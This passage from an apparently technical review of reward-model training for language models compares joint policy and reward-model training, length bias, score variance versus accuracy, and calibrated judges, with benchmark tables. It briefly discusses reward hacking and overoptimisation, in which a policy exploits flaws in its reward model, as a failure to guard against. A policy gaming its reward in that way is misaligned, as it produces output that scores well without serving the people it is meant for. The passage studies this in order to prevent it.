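| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.61 | 57.22 |
| Reasoning and self-graded instructions | – | 62.39 |
| Preferences and self-graded instructions | 43.11 | 84.70 |
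| Preferences and reasoning | 31.43 | 85.15 |
| All three | 44.84 | – |

Without preference data, the model remained a poor judge, even with maths problems to keep part of its training accurate. Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards are not enough to build a reliable judge, at least when the starting model has had no instruction training. They answer the circularity objection by arguing that preference data provides an "external anchor" against reward hacking. URPO therefore needs no new labels, but it keeps using existing ones throughout training. These fixed datasets can become outdated as the policy changes.

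The model with the best RewardBench score (85.15, against 83.55 for the dedicated reward model) never graded its own answers, and it wrote much worse than the starting model. Self-grading clearly helped with following open-ended instructions, but the results don't show that it improved judging.

Combining the roles could add another bias, a preference for the model's own answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, found that most judges favoured answers from their own model or family more than human labels and six control judges did. In URPO, every self-graded answer comes from the judge's own model, so a general preference for its own style can't change which answer wins, but a preference for the most typical version of that style still could.

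### Feedback that fits the current agent

More direct evidence that a judge should change with its policy comes from search agents, language models that answer questions by issuing a series of search queries. In *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the agent can pause and ask a critic what to do next. The critic writes advice instead of giving a score, so it isn't a reward model in the usual sense. One 7-billion-parameter model is both the agent and the critic.

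CAFE alternates between training the agent and training the critic that advises it. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning on whether its final answers are correct. DPO then trains the critic on pairs of attempts at the same question that had gone similarly until the agent asked for help, teaching it to prefer the advice from the successful attempt over the advice from the failed one. Training is not purely circular because both models learn from an outside answer key.

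Liu and colleagues ran five rounds of training on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and measured performance by the average of two answer-matching scores. The average started at 67.7 and rose to 71.3 when they trained only the critic, 83.6 when they trained only the agent, and 86.6 when they alternated between the two. The alternating version received both kinds of update, so some of its lead may come from extra training.

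The researchers also paired agents with critics from different rounds. In rounds three to five, each agent did best with the critic from its own round. The final critic was not the best for every earlier agent, as it should have been if later critics were simply better. Liu and colleagues conclude that each critic fits the mistakes of its own agent. The same pattern would appear if agents had learned to follow the kind of advice they received in training, which is also possible. Either way, the result differs from those of SAVE and Mutual-Taught, whose reward models helped policies that had not trained with them.

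### Does a length bias grow in the loop?

Lamparth and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF already amplifies length bias, and a loop that turns the longer answers into new labels could make the bias worse. Mutual-Taught is especially vulnerable because, if an update makes the policy's answers longer, the next reward model is trained on pairs in which the preferred answer is usually the longer one.

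The table compares average answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2 after training with a frozen reward model and with one that updates during training.

| Average length in characters | Before training | Frozen reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-Taught, Llama 3 8B | 1,899 | 1,930 | 2,177 |
| R2M, Llama 3 8B | 1,899 | 2,186 | 2,011 |
| R2M, Qwen2.5-3B | 2,218 | 3,174 | 2,911 |

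Mutual-Taught's answers became longer, even though the algorithm picked the shortest above-average answer as the winner in each DPO pair. When the researchers used its reward models to train Mistral, the second reward-model update raised the raw win rate by 6.0 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 1.3, which also suggests longer answers. With R2M, updating the reward model reduced the growth in length. A self-labelling loop therefore doesn't always increase length bias, though none of these experiments measured the reward model's preference for length with quality held fixed.

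SAVE's results provide only indirect evidence. Accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, rose from 80.0% to 82.3%, so SAVE probably didn't make style biases worse overall. But the policy could write at most 1,024 tokens, which limited how far any length bias could develop.

A developer can also correct for length inside the training loop. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a policy that labels its own new answers using the reward implied by its earlier DPO training. The winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. After a length penalty was subtracted from the implied reward before choosing the pairs, the winning answers were on average 21 characters shorter. This combines joint training with a correction to the scores, and it prevents one known bias from entering the next round's labels.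 As with any length correction, someone still has to judge how much of the extra length was justified.

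## How does each approach change accuracy, and does accuracy predict a better policy?

Researchers usually judge a change to a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, because testing it by training a policy takes far more compute. But accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and a policy's progress depends on the score gaps between its own answers.

### The same ranking with a different spread

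*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures spread by the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's answers to a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared gap between two answers drawn at random from the policy, so answers the policy almost never generates contribute little to it.

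Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C equally often, and answer D once in a thousand times. The two reward models below rank the four answers identically, so if the wide scores are the true rewards, both models are perfectly accurate.

| Answer | Probability | Wide scores | Narrow scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.0 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.001 | −1.0 | −1.00 |
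| Variance | | 0.169 | 0.0055 |

Both sets of scores run from −1 to 1, but in the narrow set most of that range lies between D and the other answers. With plain gradient ascent and a separate parameter for each answer, the average true reward at first rises ten times more slowly under the narrow scores. A KL penalty makes the difference permanent, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the exact solution gives A a probability of 0.67 under the wide scores and 0.37 under the narrow ones.

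Which reward model is better depends on the policy. A weaker policy might write C and D half the time each and almost never write A or B. The gap between C and D is 1.0 in the wide scores and 1.9 in the narrow ones, so the narrow scores would train this policy nearly twice as fast.

The paper proves a general version of the slowdown. The time a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance at the start of training. This bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. When the variance is low, the gradient is small and changes slowly, so the policy can't quickly reach a region where learning speeds up. The bound is loose. In the example, the narrow scores make the variance 31 times smaller, which raises the minimum time about threefold, but training actually slows tenfold.

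The researchers also prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost entirely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good answer and ranks nearly all the others wrongly. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every possible answer, which language models don't have. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. Accuracy still matters, because an inaccurate reward model is more likely to cause overoptimisation in a long run, and a perfectly accurate one is always optimal for best-of-$n$, which uses only the order of the scores.

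### Testing spread against accuracy

To test the theory, the researchers used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward model and trained a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They fitted five reward models to gold labels. The share of prompts whose labelled pairs came from the policy itself ranged from 100% to 0%, and the other prompts used pairs from a stored dataset of other models' answers. They made another reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order, and put all the scores on a common scale.

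| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed scores never misranked a pair, but the policy's gold reward rose much more slowly with them than with less accurate reward models. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model did better than the gold scores. In longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner with a learned reward model and sometimes fell. At a given gold reward, policies trained with more accurate reward models had usually moved less from their starting point.

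After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on stored answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative correlations are partly due to the compressed one, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow. Among the five learned reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The evidence that variance is a separate cause comes from the two sets of gold scores.

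Another experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that increased gold reward the most differed between policies, as the theory predicts. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but not in the gold reward, because it ranked outputs wrongly too often.

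Fein and colleagues cite RewardBench 2's finding that RLHF works better when the reward model and the policy start from the same base language model. They suggest that a preference for familiar style could partly explain this. If so, some of the apparent benefit might not be an improvement in quality.

### How closely does policy quality follow accuracy?

An earlier experiment gives a rough size for the link. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models from Llama 3 8B by reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold standard while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, the researchers optimised a policy against the proxy and another against the gold reward model, with identical settings, and calculated

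$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_{\text{start}})}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

where $J$ is the average gold score of a policy's answers. A value of 1 means that training on the proxy achieved the whole gain that training on the gold reward model achieved.

The rank correlation between this ratio and the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. More accurate reward models tended to give better policies, but similarly accurate ones could give policies that differed widely. Wen and colleagues attribute PPO's weaker correlation to its more aggressive optimisation. The 90 pairings reuse the same ten reward models, so they are not 90 independent observations.

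The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the test compared a very good answer with a middling one. For best-of-$n$, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, because the reward model then has to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. Accuracy on maths questions correlated at 0.61 with the gain on maths under best-of-$n$, but only at 0.15 under PPO. Labelling more answers to each prompt made accuracy more predictive, even with the same total labelling budget.

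One result seems to conflict with the case for on-policy tests. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's answers with answers from the policy's own starting model, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-$n$ and rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. This is probably because their reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, so a model that was worse on one set of answers was probably worse on others too. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, the training answers came from different sources, and accuracy on stored answers rose while accuracy on the policy's answers fell. A stored benchmark is therefore a reasonable guide when reward models differ only in label errors, but it is misleading when they learn from different sources of answers. Joint training is closer to the second situation, since it deliberately changes which answers the reward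 model learns from.

### A fixed reward that stayed calibrated

The main argument for updating a reward model is that it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* checked a fixed reward against the true answers throughout training. The reward came from a 26-billion-parameter language model that answers multiple-choice questions with probabilities. The model read a maths problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and output the probability that the final answer was correct. The researchers averaged this probability over both orders of the options, adjusted it with two constants fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions from four other models, and made no further changes.

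A reward of this kind is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct. The researchers sorted the policy's 25,600 training answers into ten bins by reward and compared each bin's average reward with its share of correct answers. The average discrepancy was 0.074. It was 0.141 for the same underlying network adjusted in the same way but without the special training. The calibration therefore carried over from the other models' solutions to those of a new and changing policy.

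The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH500 in 100 steps. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%. The average solution grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. Training on the answer key lengthened solutions to 1,049 tokens, so the growth was evidently part of getting more problems right, not length bias.

Even here, a better reward did not clearly produce a better policy. The policy trained with the less well calibrated judge reached 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference is within the noise of a single run. One reason is that GRPO compares answers to the same problem, and in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. In those groups, a more accurate reward model adds no useful training signal.

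The calibration did not hold everywhere. On 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A policy trained only on those problems scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key, though this gap too could be noise. On stored programming answers, the judge was right only 74% of the time when its unadjusted probability exceeded 0.9.

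These results show that a fixed reward can keep working through a short run of 100 steps, but the conditions were favourable. The judge had 15 times as many parameters as the policy, the questions had definite answers, and the calibration data came from similar problems. The company that built the judge also ran the experiments, with one run per setting. The reward might still have failed in a longer run. In the *Cooper* experiments, a fixed reward model about as large as the policy failed at around step 120, although the two set-ups differ too much to compare step counts directly.

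### The main results side by side

The table gives one headline result for each main method. The last column compares a policy trained with the unmodified or fixed reward model to one trained with the modified or updated one. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. A dash means the study's headline result is about the policy, not the reward model's accuracy.

| Method | What changed | Accuracy test | Accuracy, before → after | Policy, before → after |
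|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score calibration, Huang and colleagues | A fitted length curve subtracted from the scores | RewardBench | Average gain of 2.9 points over 33 reward models | AlpacaEval 2: 41.8% → 51.4% |
| Mechanistic reward shaping, Fein and colleagues | A length direction removed from the activations | RewardBench 2 | 70.1% → 69.3% | No policy trained; best-of-64 on GSM8K: 62.1% → 62.8% |
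| Off-policy correction | Old comparisons reweighted and the reward model refitted twice | – | – | Summaries preferred by the gold model: 62.9% → 73.6% |
| Wolf and colleagues | New gold labels over four rounds | – | – | Gold score beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats: negative → still positive at that distance |
| Cooper | New labels from an answer checker at every step | – | – | Five maths benchmarks: 29.2% → 58.0% |
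| SAVE, Wang and colleagues | The reward model's own labels for new answers | Six benchmarks | 76.0% → 77.3% | AlpacaEval 2: 51.7% → 53.3% |
| Mutual-Taught | The newer policy's answers marked as better | RewardBench | 84.7% → 87.0% | AlpacaEval 2: 47.2% → 54.1% |

We can't rank these methods by the size of their gains. Cooper's gain is the largest because its baseline collapsed. Training directly on the answer checker reached 57.5%. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates aren't comparable either, because Wang and colleagues compared their policies with GPT-5.2, whereas Huang and colleagues used the benchmark's standard opponent, a much older GPT-4 model. The off-policy and multi-round experiments used a gold reward model instead of human raters.

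Accuracy gains are also hard to compare, because random guessing scores lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench and reward models start at different accuracies. On RewardBench, SAVE raised accuracy from 93.0% to 93.9% and Mutual-Taught raised it from 84.7% to 87.0%. Mutual-Taught's gain is more than twice as large in percentage points, but the two methods eliminated similar shares of their reward models' errors, 13% for SAVE and 15% for Mutual-Taught.

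None of these rows compares joint training with post-hoc correction from the same starting reward model and policy. Huang et al. and Fein et al. compared post-hoc corrections with each other, and Wang et al. compared SAVE with other ways of training a reward model further.

In the three rows that report both a rise in accuracy and a trained policy, the policy improved too. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence because they change fewer things at once, but their results are mixed. SAVE's more accurate reward model trained better fresh policies than the original reward model. The Qwen3 policy's win rate on Arena-Hard was 31.9% before training, 33.9% after training with SAVE's reward model, and 30.2% after training with the original. But when the smaller Qwen2.5 policy trained jointly with SAVE, its raw win rate fell from 24.4% to 21.6% while its length-controlled win rate rose,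 so whether it improved depends on whether one controls for length.

ODIN and FiMi-RM, however, produced better policies even though they slightly lowered the accuracy of some reward models. Training Mutual-Taught's reward model only on self-labelled pairs hardly changed its accuracy but made the policy worse. A change of a point or two in accuracy, in either direction, is therefore weak evidence of whether the policy improved.

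### Why score calibration gained accuracy and activation editing lost some

Both post-hoc methods in the table remove a preference related to length, but one raised accuracy by nearly three points and the other lowered it by 0.8. Differences between the benchmarks explain part of this gap. Corrections against length tend to raise accuracy on RewardBench because the shorter answer is better in most of its pairs. Fein and colleagues tested on RewardBench 2 and built their length direction from maths solutions, which make up only part of that benchmark.

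The two studies also used different reward models. Huang and colleagues took theirs from the August 2024 leaderboard, and those with a stronger length preference gained more from the correction. Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models, which had less of this preference to remove. These models penalised verbose maths solutions, so the correction often had to raise the scores of long answers.

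The four newer reward models lost about 0.65 points of accuracy on average. But a reward model's age can't fully explain the change in accuracy, because the older DeBERTa model also lost accuracy, even though it strongly preferred long answers. It scored only 26.4% on RewardBench 2 before the correction, so it had little skill for the correction to reveal.

The ranking of score calibration and activation editing reverses in best-of-64 selection. Fein and colleagues attribute this to score calibration pooling answers from different prompts. On AlpacaEval, score calibration cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled answers. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the absolute correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12 with score calibration and fell to 0.04 with activation editing. Best-of-64 selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the pooled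 figure greatly overstates how much of the relevant bias score calibration removed.

### Could removing a bias slow learning?

Corrections often narrow the spread of a reward model's scores. For one Skywork model, removing the position directions cut the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 11.9. The same correction changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points for every Skywork model. A reward model with the same accuracy and less spread resembles the compressed gold scores that trained a policy slowly, which suggests that a correction could slow policy training even when accuracy stays the same.

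Neither Huang and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues measured the speed of policy training before and after correction, so we can only infer how much correction would slow it. If correction shrinks every gap between scores in the same proportion, multiplying the corrected scores by a constant or reducing the KL penalty $\beta$ by the same factor would compensate. GRPO in its usual form makes this adjustment automatically, since it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation.

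Uneven narrowing is harder to fix, but it need not be harmful. Write the score as $q + b$, where $q$ reflects quality and $b$ is a length bonus unrelated to quality among the policy's answers. The variance is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(b)$$

and a perfect correction removes only the second term. The policy's score rises more slowly afterwards. In the simplest case, with equally likely answers and a separate parameter for each, its true quality rises exactly as fast as before, because the length bonus was contributing nothing to it. Learning slows in a way that matters only if the correction also removes part of $q$, as it would if longer answers really were better.

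Correcting for length is also likely to narrow scores only slightly in current reward models. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, subtracting the best straight-line fit removes a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in scores. That share is about half at the correlation of 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT in 2023, but less than 2% for the four newer reward models on AlpacaEval, whose correlations were at most 0.134 in absolute value. Hedging and position are a greater concern, because removing those directions narrowed some models' scores far more than removing length did.

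The existing experiments could not have detected slower learning, because best-of-64 selection and the DPO experiments with calibrated scores depend only on the order of the scores. A slowdown would appear only in reinforcement learning on new answers, where the size of the gaps between scores affects the update.
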